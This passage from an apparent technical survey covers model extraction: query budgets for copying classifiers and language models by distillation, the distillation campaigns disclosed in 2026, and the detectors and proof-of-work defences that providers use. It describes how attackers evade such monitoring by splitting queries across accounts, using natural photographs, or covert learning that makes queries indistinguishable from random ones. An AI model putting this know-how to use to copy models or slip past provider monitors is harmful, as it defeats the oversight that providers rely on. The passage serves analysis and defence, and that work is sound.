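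Adversarial augmentation did worse than random querying at every budget up to 10,000 queries. An altered copy uses a query but looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker sees only half as many different images. The copies may show more precisely where the boundary lies, but that seems of little use before the substitute has learned the main differences between classes.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that selection helps most from about 10,000 queries onward, because a substitute trained on fewer answers cannot rank images well. The averages fit this explanation, but the individual results vary too much to confirm it. Against the pretrained target, agreement from random querying fell from 72.14% with 5,000 images to 69.16% with 20,000. Active learning's lead of about 4.5 points at 20,000 queries may therefore come partly from an unlucky random run. The paper gives no standard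 deviations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Budgets of 10 to 100 queries

With very few queries, a poor selection rule can do much worse than random querying. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* tests this on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where the nodes might be researchers linked by shared publications. Its attack, described earlier, clusters the nodes and queries one near the centre of each cluster. The table gives agreement after 100 queries on two datasets, Physics and CS, averaged over three runs.

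| Selection | Physics | CS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 74.5% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| k-center | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| Margin | 83.4% | 76.1% |
| Clustering (k-means) | 92.7% | 79.2% |

Entropy was 34 points worse than random querying on Physics, and k-center was about 20 points worse on CS. But k-center had the best record against random querying in the experiments by Pal and colleagues, which used at least 100 times as many queries. This reversal fits the earlier argument that a learner with a small budget should first label typical inputs, which clustering selects.

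With 100 queries, clustering improved agreement by 2 to 6 points on all five datasets. With only ten queries, the gain depended heavily on the dataset and the models. On the Cora citation network, clustering raised agreement from 56.3% to 69.6% for one pair of models. On Pubmed, another citation network, it raised one copy's accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.9%, with a standard deviation of three to four points.

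This attack reached 91% accuracy on Physics with 100 queries, compared with about 5,000 for an earlier method. Choosing the queries accounts for only part of that reduction. The attack represents the nodes with a network that it obtains without queries. With that network, 100 random queries already gave 86.0% accuracy.

*CEGA* (2025) also studies graph networks, but chooses the nodes over several rounds, using each round's answers to guide the next. On six datasets, with 2 to 20 queries per class, its method consistently outperformed other active-learning methods. Its lead grew as the budget rose from 2 queries per class to between 10 and 15. With a larger budget, a rule that depends on earlier answers has more of them to use, whereas clustering can choose good nodes before any answers arrive.

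Selection also matters less when the budget is large. If the budget covers the whole pool, every rule sends the same inputs. Even with a smaller budget, random querying may leave little error to remove. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) uses one logistic regression model to copy another that predicts income from census data. With random queries that returned only labels, the two models disagreed on 34.2% of test points at the smallest of five budgets and on 0.5% at the largest.

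### Rare classes

Random querying is least efficient when the target model rarely assigns one of its labels. If it assigns a particular label to one pool image in 1,000, a random sample of 100 images has less than a 10% chance of including an example, and a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten. A selection rule that found such images more often could save many queries.

The graph experiments provide direct evidence that selection can help find more classes. Over 100 runs on the CS dataset, clustering found more of them than random querying did when the budget was small. Both found every class once the budget was large enough.

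The evidence from images is less clear. The k-center rule gained an average of 3.3 points on traffic signs but only 1.0 on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes. However, on IMDB, which has only two classes, it gained almost as much as on traffic signs. Pal and colleagues did not vary the balance of classes while keeping everything else the same, so their results cannot separate its effect from those of other differences between the targets.

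As in the earlier four-group example, a rule based on the substitute's predictions can miss a rare class entirely. Clustering does not depend on those predictions, so it avoids this if images of the rare class look different from the rest.

### Tuning and learned policies

Selection rules have settings, such as the number of rounds and the size of the first random sample, and trying different settings uses queries. *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* (2023) tests active learning on eight problems, assuming the learner does not know the best settings in advance. Most methods sometimes did worse than random sampling, and some often did much worse. The paper also points out that running a method several times to find good settings can use more labels than random sampling.

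Tuning a selection rule can require extra queries, because each new setting may select different inputs that the attacker must pay to have labelled. Suppose a well-tuned rule needs 20,000 queries to match 30,000 random ones. If finding the right setting takes two trial runs of 10,000 queries each, and the attacker cannot reuse the answers, the total is 40,000. A random sample needs no extra queries for tuning, because the attacker can train any number of substitutes on the same answers.

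An attacker can learn during the attack which inputs are worth sending, instead of using a fixed rule. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) proposed a policy based on reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Pal and colleagues, the policy relies on ImageNet's hierarchy of categories to choose photographs, so the attacker needs an already sorted pool. Orekondy and colleagues say that the policy improves query efficiency "in certain settings". They also estimate that an attacker could make a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30. At that price, saving a third of the queries makes little practical difference.

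Other researchers have since used Knockoff Nets without its learned policy. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022, *How to Steer Your Adversary*) tested a defence against a version in which the attacker chooses a set of inputs beforehand and sends them in random order. They used this version partly because adaptive queries might look suspicious to the provider, and they still describe its performance as state of the art.

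Comparing results from different papers can make selection rules look more effective than they are. Oliynyk and colleagues list attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, including two that used 30,000 label-only queries and unrelated photographs. The attack by Pal and colleagues reached 78.36% agreement with the target, and the committee method in *Army of Thieves* reached 84.12%. But the second attack also learned from images it never sent to the target, and the two targets may have differed, so the six-point gap does not measure the benefit of using a committee.

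## Query budgets in the copying of large language models

The classifiers in the previous section returned one label per query. A large language model returns text that can run to thousands of tokens, so one query can supply far more to learn from. The attacker's goal is also usually narrower. A company that trains its model on a rival's answers wants to improve it at particular tasks, such as writing software, and doesn't need to reproduce everything the rival's model does. The company also starts with a capable model.

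Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling someone else's model without permission is model extraction.

### BERT classifiers and random words

Early attacks on models built from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, showed how much starting from a pretrained model helps an attacker. Developers adapt BERT to a task by training it further on labelled examples. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied the adapted models by sending them random words, with a few adjustments for each task. For MNLI, where the target compares two sentences, the second "sentence" repeated the first with three words replaced. The copies also started from BERT, and each attack used as many queries as the target had training examples.

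| Task | Queries | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,349 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 392,702 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |

(The first two rows give accuracy in percent. The third gives F1, which measures how far the words of the answer overlap with the correct ones.)

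Random pixels had mostly failed against image classifiers. Random words probably work better because BERT encodes a meaning for each word even in a nonsensical sentence, and the substitute already encodes those meanings before the first query.

Krishna and colleagues also tested which nonsense queries were most useful. They trained five versions of the SQuAD target that differed only in their random starting conditions, and ranked queries by how closely the five agreed. The queries with the most agreement produced better copies than randomly chosen queries, and those with the least agreement produced worse copies. Query by committee would favour queries that cause disagreement, but among substitute models rather than versions of the target. When versions of the same target disagree about a meaningless question, the answer probably reflects chance differences in training and is of little use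 to a copy. An attacker with access to only one version of the target cannot compute this ranking.

### How much one query returns

A classifier with ten classes returns at most 3.3 bits per answer. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can return up to 16.6 bits per token, or 16,600 bits in an answer of 1,000 tokens. The attacker trains the substitute to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, so one such answer yields 1,000 training examples. However, the attacker chooses only the prompt, and the target generates the rest of the text.

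Attacks with the same query budget can yield very different amounts of text. An attacker who sends 1,000 multiple-choice questions and asks only for a letter gets about 1,000 tokens. If the attacker instead asks for worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, the same questions yield five million tokens.

Tokens are a better measure, but they overstate what a capable substitute learns, because it could have predicted most of them itself. Suppose the substitute gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 950 tokens in an answer and 0.1 to each of the other 50. A token with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of new information for the substitute. The 950 easy tokens carry 144 bits and the 50 hard ones carry 166, so the whole answer carries about 310 bits, less than 2% of the maximum. Some of those bits reflect only chance wording, since the target might have phrased the same answer differently.

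Hidden reasoning makes the number of queries an even less informative measure of what an attacker obtains. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer. An attacker who sees only the final answer, such as 204, gets a few tokens, while one who also sees the reasoning may get thousands. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the company withholds this reasoning because access to it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. Anthropic returns a summary, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A provider can thus reduce what each query reveals without limiting how many queries a customer sends.

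The cost of an attack also depends on the number of tokens in each answer. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, a million answers cost $25,000 if each is 1,000 tokens long and $250,000 if each is 10,000 tokens long.

### Choosing prompts for distillation

For an attacker who wants to improve a capable model at one task, a small number of well-chosen examples can be enough. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and obtained reasoning and answers for them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They then reduced the collection to 1,000 examples:

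1. They removed examples with errors or poor formatting.
2. They removed questions that either of two smaller public models could already answer.
3. They drew questions from many different subjects, favouring those on which Gemini's reasoning was longest.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a public model with 32 billion parameters, on the result and compared it with the same model trained on other selections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests: a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

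| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for variety only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest reasoning | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by all three steps | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,029 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the examples chosen by the full selection procedure worked almost as well as training on all 59,029. The procedure beat random selection by 13 percentage points on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems. On the other two tests the lead was 2.4 and 5.6 points. Training on examples selected for variety alone did no better on AIME than no training.

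These savings are in training examples. Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini all the questions before filtering them, and the third filtering step depended on the length of its answers, so the 1,000 examples took about 59,000 queries. An attacker could save queries by filtering out easy questions beforehand, because that step uses only public models and known solutions, and it removed more than half of the questions remaining at that stage. A random sample of 1,000 questions would have needed only 1,000 queries and produced most of the improvement on MATH500.

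The starting model matters at least as much as the selection of examples. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models of the same size but different generations on the same 817 examples. The newer one answered about 57% of the AIME problems correctly and the older one about 9%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the newer model had already learned the necessary mathematics in pre-training, and that the examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. If so, 817 examples would not be enough to teach the mathematics to a model that lacked it.

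More data still helped. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the reasoning model R1, trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 outputs from R1 and an earlier model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, 22.6 points more than the one trained on 1,000 chosen examples. The answers also came from a different source, so the gain is not due to volume alone.

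Sending a language model the same prompt more than once can be useful because each answer may reach the solution by a different route, whereas a consistent classifier returns the same label every time. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that collecting up to 16 answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge a training set.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In 2026, US companies and government agencies reported far more queries in suspected distillation campaigns than the experiments above used. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* breaks the total down by company.

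The next disclosure was a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee, in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest known attack of its kind on the company. AsiaOne reported this in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), citing Reuters. According to Euronext's version of the story, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 1,150 per account over the whole period. Anthropic's September threat report added a larger count for Alibaba and figures for four other companies. All the counts in the table are Anthropic's.

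| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
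| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts cannot be added. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic may also have attributed earlier traffic to Alibaba only after sending the letter.

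On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it cited no technical evidence. Google reported over 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

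In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. This rough count is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba alone would come to 151 billion tokens.

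The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that. R1 dates from early 2025, so these two models could have contributed only to later versions, if at all.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, according to Euronext. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

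In July, China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, according to a summary by CSET in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. It responded to the agencies on 9 September in a statement that Sinocism translated as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation "a neutral technical means" that US companies also use, according to CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*.

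### How much of this was necessary

The campaign counts are at best upper bounds on the number of queries needed to copy a capability. If a company gained the capability it wanted from 151 million queries, a small fraction of them might have been enough. To find the minimum, someone would have to train the same starting model on samples of different sizes and measure the capability each time, as Muennighoff and colleagues did for mathematics. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it does not give a number.

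Many of the exchanges were not training examples. In Anthropic's account, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu sent over three million exchanges in ten days, most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. Another company sent over 12,000 requests to test ways to extract hidden reasoning, and most of them failed. Software tasks also raise the count, because a model working as an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one.

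Other practices make the counts too low. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company can train on such transcripts without sending any queries. The counts also omit traffic that the provider fails to detect or attribute, and queries to other providers' models. Even an upper bound on how much data was needed would have to include everything the company trained on, which no outsider knows.

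The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that much of the success of Moonshot's Kimi model came from talent, infrastructure and resources. But the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Nobody can convert either view into a number of queries without a version of Kimi or Qwen trained on everything except the disputed answers.

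The s1 experiment used 59,000 queries, about 2,600 times fewer than the 151 million attributed to Alibaba. However, it tested mathematics and science questions with known answers, while Alibaba's alleged targets included long software tasks, which may require many more examples. Theory does not yet provide a better estimate, because the proven bound for models of low logit rank is far too large to use as a budget.

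## Query efficiency and the risk of detection

Providers uncovered the distillation campaigns of 2026 by examining their own traffic. An attacker who sends millions of queries may stand out by volume, but cutting that to a few very informative queries can make the attack easier to notice, because customers rarely send anything like them.

The number of extra queries an attacker needs in order to resemble an ordinary customer depends on the target. Constructed inputs save the most queries on linear classifiers, but most of them lie very close to the decision boundary, where few customers' inputs fall. On deep image classifiers, selection rules saved far fewer queries, and the photographs they picked were still ordinary pictures. Data-free attacks need millions of queries, and the images they generate look artificial.

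### Detecting unusual spacing between queries

The best-known detector examines the distances between a customer's queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, start from the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is close to normally distributed. They expect distances between an honest customer's queries to look similar. An attacker who makes new inputs from old ones controls these distances, which should disturb the pattern. PRADA works as follows:

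1. When a customer sends an input, the detector measures its distance to the nearest stored input from the same customer that the model put in the same class. For images, this is the Euclidean distance between the pixel values.
2. The detector adds the distance to the customer's record. To save memory, it stores the input itself only if the distance is large enough.
3. Once the record holds more than 100 distances, the detector discards outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic. This lies between 0 and 1, and low values mean that the distances do not fit a normal distribution.
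4. If the statistic falls below a threshold chosen by the provider, the detector raises an alarm.

Jacobian-based augmentation is easy to catch this way because it moves every pixel by the same step. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a step of 0.1 puts each altered image about √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from its original, ignoring pixels already fully black or white. Many such images produce a spike in the recorded distances, whereas distances between natural images form a bell shape.

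Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. The table shows how many queries each attack sent before PRADA detected it.

| Target and threshold | False alarms | Line search from random inputs | Jacobian-based augmentation | Larger steps towards random classes | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
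| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

These counts include an opening phase in which the attacker sent only natural images (100 digits or 430 signs) or, for the line search, 5,000 random inputs. PRADA usually raised the alarm soon after the attacker switched to constructed inputs. It missed one attack on the traffic signs at the lower thresholds because that attack's step size happened to produce distances like those between natural images.

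Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack but also set off many false alarms when Juuti and colleagues simulated honest use by a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. The alarms occurred because these pictures are unusually close together. The 0.1% in the table excludes this case, and Juuti and colleagues conclude that PRADA may not suit every service.

The false-alarm rates may also understate how many customers would be wrongly flagged, because they measure the share of 50-query blocks that contained an alarm. If each block had an independent 0.6% chance of raising an alarm, about half of all customers who sent 6,000 queries would trigger at least one. In practice, the alarms are probably concentrated among customers with unusual data, who trigger them repeatedly.

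Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knows the detector would need three to ten additional queries for every original one to keep the distances looking normal. This is a lower bound because it assumes that suitable inputs exist, and several simple ways of making them failed. Their largest estimated total was about 110,000 queries, which would cost only $11 at the Amazon rate.

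### Natural photographs raise no alarm

Pal and colleagues tested PRADA against their own attack, which uses ImageNet photographs, and against Jacobian-based augmentation. PRADA stopped the augmentation attack after 210 queries on digits, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on traffic signs. It raised no alarm during 30,000 photograph queries, even though the attacker chose the photographs with DeepFool and the k-center rule. The other selection rules gave similar results.

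The chosen photographs were close to the substitute's decision boundary but not unusually close to one another, because two photographs can both be hard to classify and still have very different pixels. PRADA measures only pixel distances, so the attacker could select photographs this way without becoming easier to detect.

### Comparing queries with the training data

A customer of a digit recogniser would not normally send it photographs of dogs, however naturally these are spaced. Later detectors look for this kind of mismatch. The simplest check each query separately and treat it as suspicious if the model's confidence is low, or if a related score called energy is high. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, instead compare a group of recent queries from one account with the training data:

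1. For each class, the provider stores the mean and covariance of the training images' features, which are the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a class.
2. For each account, the detector keeps the features of the latest 16 or 32 queries and groups them by predicted class.
3. The detector measures how far each group's distribution is from that of the training images in the same class. It averages these distances, giving larger groups more weight.
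4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label.

The distance in step 3 is the squared Fréchet distance. With a single feature, it is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the training images of cats. If an account's supposed cats have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, the distance is 4.25. Some of those images may individually look like training images, but the group as a whole does not.

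Before making this comparison, the detector moves each query's features towards the centres of the classes to which the model assigns high probability. This reduces false alarms from honest customers whose images have a different background or resolution.

The table gives the percentage of attack queries each detector let through when its threshold accepted 95% of honest ones.

| Target | Honest queries | Attack queries | Confidence | Energy | PRADA | D-ADD |
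|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Test images | Clothing | 5.26 | 2.16 | 95.64 | 0.00 |
| Digits | Three digits from another source | Clothing | 57.58 | 53.66 | 25.11 | 5.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | CIFAR-100 | 34.46 | 35.47 | 95.52 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine classes from another source | CIFAR-100 | 57.80 | 58.11 | 49.20 | 5.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Test images | CIFAR-10 | 60.14 | 65.17 | 70.21 | 4.78 |
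| Flowers | Test images | Indoor scenes | 51.18 | 63.53 | 17.65 | 0.00 |

A detector that accepted 95% of queries at random would score 95, so PRADA did no better than chance in two of these tests. D-ADD did much better in every test. However, at this setting every detector rejects 5% of honest queries. If one query in 1,000 came from an attacker, about 98% of the rejected queries would be honest.

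Mei and colleagues tested the complete defence with a more lenient threshold, and the targets' accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. Copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier did little or no better than guessing. The accuracy of a copy made with CIFAR-100 photographs fell from 87.11% to 12.42%, and that of a copy made with generated images and labels alone fell from 89.01% to 10.24%.

These results depend on the assumption that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. Mei and colleagues also tested an attacker who mixed 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images with unrelated photographs. D-ADD reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy to 27.46%, but a copy trained on the 5,000 real images alone reached 70.48%. The defence can remove the benefit of unrelated photographs, but it has no obvious way to distinguish an attacker with relevant images from a customer. The MixMatch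 attack, which uses relevant images, needed only 250 queries.

Attackers can also split their queries among accounts, which weakens both PRADA and D-ADD. Mei and colleagues estimate that defeating D-ADD this way would take thousands of accounts. That is a significant obstacle, but Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in the campaign it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes identifying malicious users as challenging in practice and turns to watermarking, which trains the target to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspected copy gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of theft, but only after the theft has happened.

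### Charging more for revealing queries

None of these detectors directly measures how much a query reveals. Juuti and colleagues describe two monitors for decision trees that come closer to doing so. One tracks how much of the input space a customer has explored, and the other tracks how close the queries are to class boundaries. Neither works for deep networks, and an honest customer may have good reason to explore much of the input space.

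A provider can avoid having to decide who is an attacker by making revealing queries more expensive. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, require each customer to solve a computational puzzle before receiving an answer:

1. The provider trains many separate models, called teachers, on parts of its training data. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 for digits and 50 for CIFAR-10.
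2. The teachers vote on each query. If they nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about the training data and the query has a low cost. If they are divided, the cost is high.
3. The provider adds up each account's costs and compares the total with that of a typical customer who has sent the same number of queries.
4. The further the account is above the typical total, the harder its next puzzle.

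The cost in step 2 comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an answer reveals about individual records. It depends on how likely random noise in the vote count would be to change the winner. If the top two classes have n₁ and n₂ votes and all the others have far fewer, this probability is about

½ erfc((n₁ − n₂)/(2σ)),

where erfc is the complementary error function and σ is the size of the noise. With σ = 10, a vote of 240 to 10 is almost certain to stand, whereas a vote of 130 to 120 has about a 24% chance of changing.

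The puzzle is to find a piece of text that, when added to a string from the server, produces a hash starting with k zero bits. (A hash is a short code computed from a text in a way that is hard to predict.) Solving the puzzle takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the server can check a solution with a single calculation.

The next table shows the effect on several attacks and on a customer who sends random relevant images. The times are in seconds, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the answers.

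| Target | Source of queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Honest customer | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 98.4% |
| Digits | Relevant images, MixMatch | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 99.5% |
| Digits | Jacobian-based augmentation | 10,000 | 73.6 | 91.1 | 81.4% |
| Digits | ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relevant images, MixMatch | 8,000 | 131.8 | 163 | 91.7% |
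| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 30,000 | 494.4 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated images | 20 million | 322,000 | 2.95 million | 87.15% |

The puzzles slowed the attack with ImageNet photographs by a factor of almost 300 and lengthened the data-free attack from under four days to 34 days. But MixMatch, which produced the best copies with the fewest queries, took only 14% longer on digits and 24% longer on CIFAR-10. The puzzles get harder mainly when inputs are unfamiliar, because teacher models trained on digits tend to disagree about other images, such as dogs. Their difficulty depends on how much the answers reveal about the training data, which can differ greatly from how much the answers improve a copy.

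Dziedzic and colleagues also tested an attacker who already had relevant images and tried to reduce the cost of queries by choosing inputs with clear answers. The queries cost less, but the copies were less accurate in most cases.

The extra computation may not deter a determined attacker. With puzzles, the CIFAR-100 attack took about 24 hours, which would cost $1.20 at an illustrative price of $0.05 an hour for a processor. Legitimate customers with unusual data could also face hard puzzles, and the experiments assumed that honest customers send images like those in the training data. To counter attackers who use multiple accounts, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty of each puzzle from the current query alone instead of from all the account's queries, but they did not test this.

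### Queries that no efficient monitor can recognise

Detectors and attacks have so far improved in turn, without a proof that either side must win. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, study whether a learner can send informative membership queries while a monitor sees every query and answer. A covert learning algorithm must meet two conditions:

- **Learning.** With high probability, the learner's final hypothesis is within ε of the best one in its class.
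- **Privacy.** A simulator that has only random labelled examples can produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient algorithm can tell from the real one.

The second condition makes the real and simulated records computationally indistinguishable. The monitor therefore learns nothing from watching that it couldn't learn from some random examples, and it can't work out which hypothesis class the learner is using.

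Covert learning is useful only when random examples are not enough. A learner that can succeed efficiently with random queries can send those and has nothing to hide. Linear classifiers can be learned this way, though it takes many more queries. For some other classes, membership queries make an apparently intractable problem easy, as with the noisy parity problem described earlier. The usual algorithms for these classes are not covert, because anyone who sees the queries and answers can learn the target too.

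Canetti and Karchmer combine each useful query with a mask that makes it look like a random string. The learner knows how the mask was made, so it can account for the mask's effect on the answers. They prove that any efficient monitor able to recognise the masked queries could also solve learning parity with noise (LPN) from random examples. If LPN is hard, their method gives covert learning algorithms for noisy parities and for decision trees whose size is polynomial in the number of features.

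Canetti and Karchmer also consider a monitor that changes the answers. A learner with some examples whose labels it can trust can either detect the changes or still learn a good hypothesis. For functions that depend on only about log n of their n features, this requires no hardness assumption, provided the monitor never sees the trusted examples. An attacker copying a commercial model would rarely have such examples, because the provider is the only source of the target's labels. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) achieves covert learning without hardness assumptions for quantum data, a different setting from an ordinary prediction service.

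In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer uses covert learning to prove a limit on monitoring. The paper calls a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from copying the model. If the LPN assumption is true, no efficient defence that only analyses queries can be both complete and sound for targets that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute.

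By the privacy condition, an efficient defence can block a covert learner only by also blocking some customers who send random inputs. A defence that blocked the learner but accepted all of those customers would distinguish the learner's queries from random ones, which no efficient algorithm can do under the LPN assumption.

### The hardness assumption after the results of late 2026

LPN is difficult only because some of the parities are wrong. Without errors, about n examples would give enough linear equations to find which of the n bits are in the secret subset. With errors, the learner can't tell which equations are correct. For n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1%, the chance that 10,000 examples are all correct is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

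Canetti and Karchmer use two versions of the assumption. Their result for noisy parities assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves LPN when the error rate is about 1/√n, as in this example. Their result for decision trees assumes that LPN with a constant error rate is sub-exponentially hard, which means that the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0, such as 0.6.

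In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, by finding algorithms that take 2^o(n) steps, where n is the number of variables. This does not by itself refute either version of the LPN assumption. LPN with a constant error rate already had an algorithm that takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, which is also less than exponential, and the assumption for decision trees allows for that.

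A faster 3-SAT algorithm does not necessarily give a faster LPN algorithm. Each LPN example involves about half of the secret bits, so a direct translation of n examples into 3-SAT uses on the order of n² variables. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n²) steps may be slower than trying all 2ⁿ subsets. A much faster 3-SAT algorithm could still break LPN. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a reason for less confidence in LPN's hardness and similar assumptions, because the main evidence for both was that researchers had failed to find a fast algorithm. Nobody has proved that LPN is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

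### How far the theory applies to real services

The theorem for decision trees covers inputs made of yes-or-no features. A covert learner's queries look as if each feature were set by a coin flip, so they are hidden only if the service accepts such inputs from honest customers. A photograph classifier could reject images of random pixels without affecting honest customers. The 2023 paper extends covert learning to other distributions in which the features are independent, but only for functions that depend on about log n of them. This extension doesn't cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

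The monitor in these proofs has access only to queries and answers, but a real provider may also know who opened an account, how the customer pays and which accounts act together, and can use that information. Anthropic, for example, described the accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February as fraudulent.

The number of queries is another possible sign of extraction. The covert learning results guarantee that this number is polynomial, but it may still be far more than a typical customer sends. A provider could cap the number of queries, but this would also restrict honest customers with heavy workloads. It would do little against an attacker who already has relevant images and so needs few queries.
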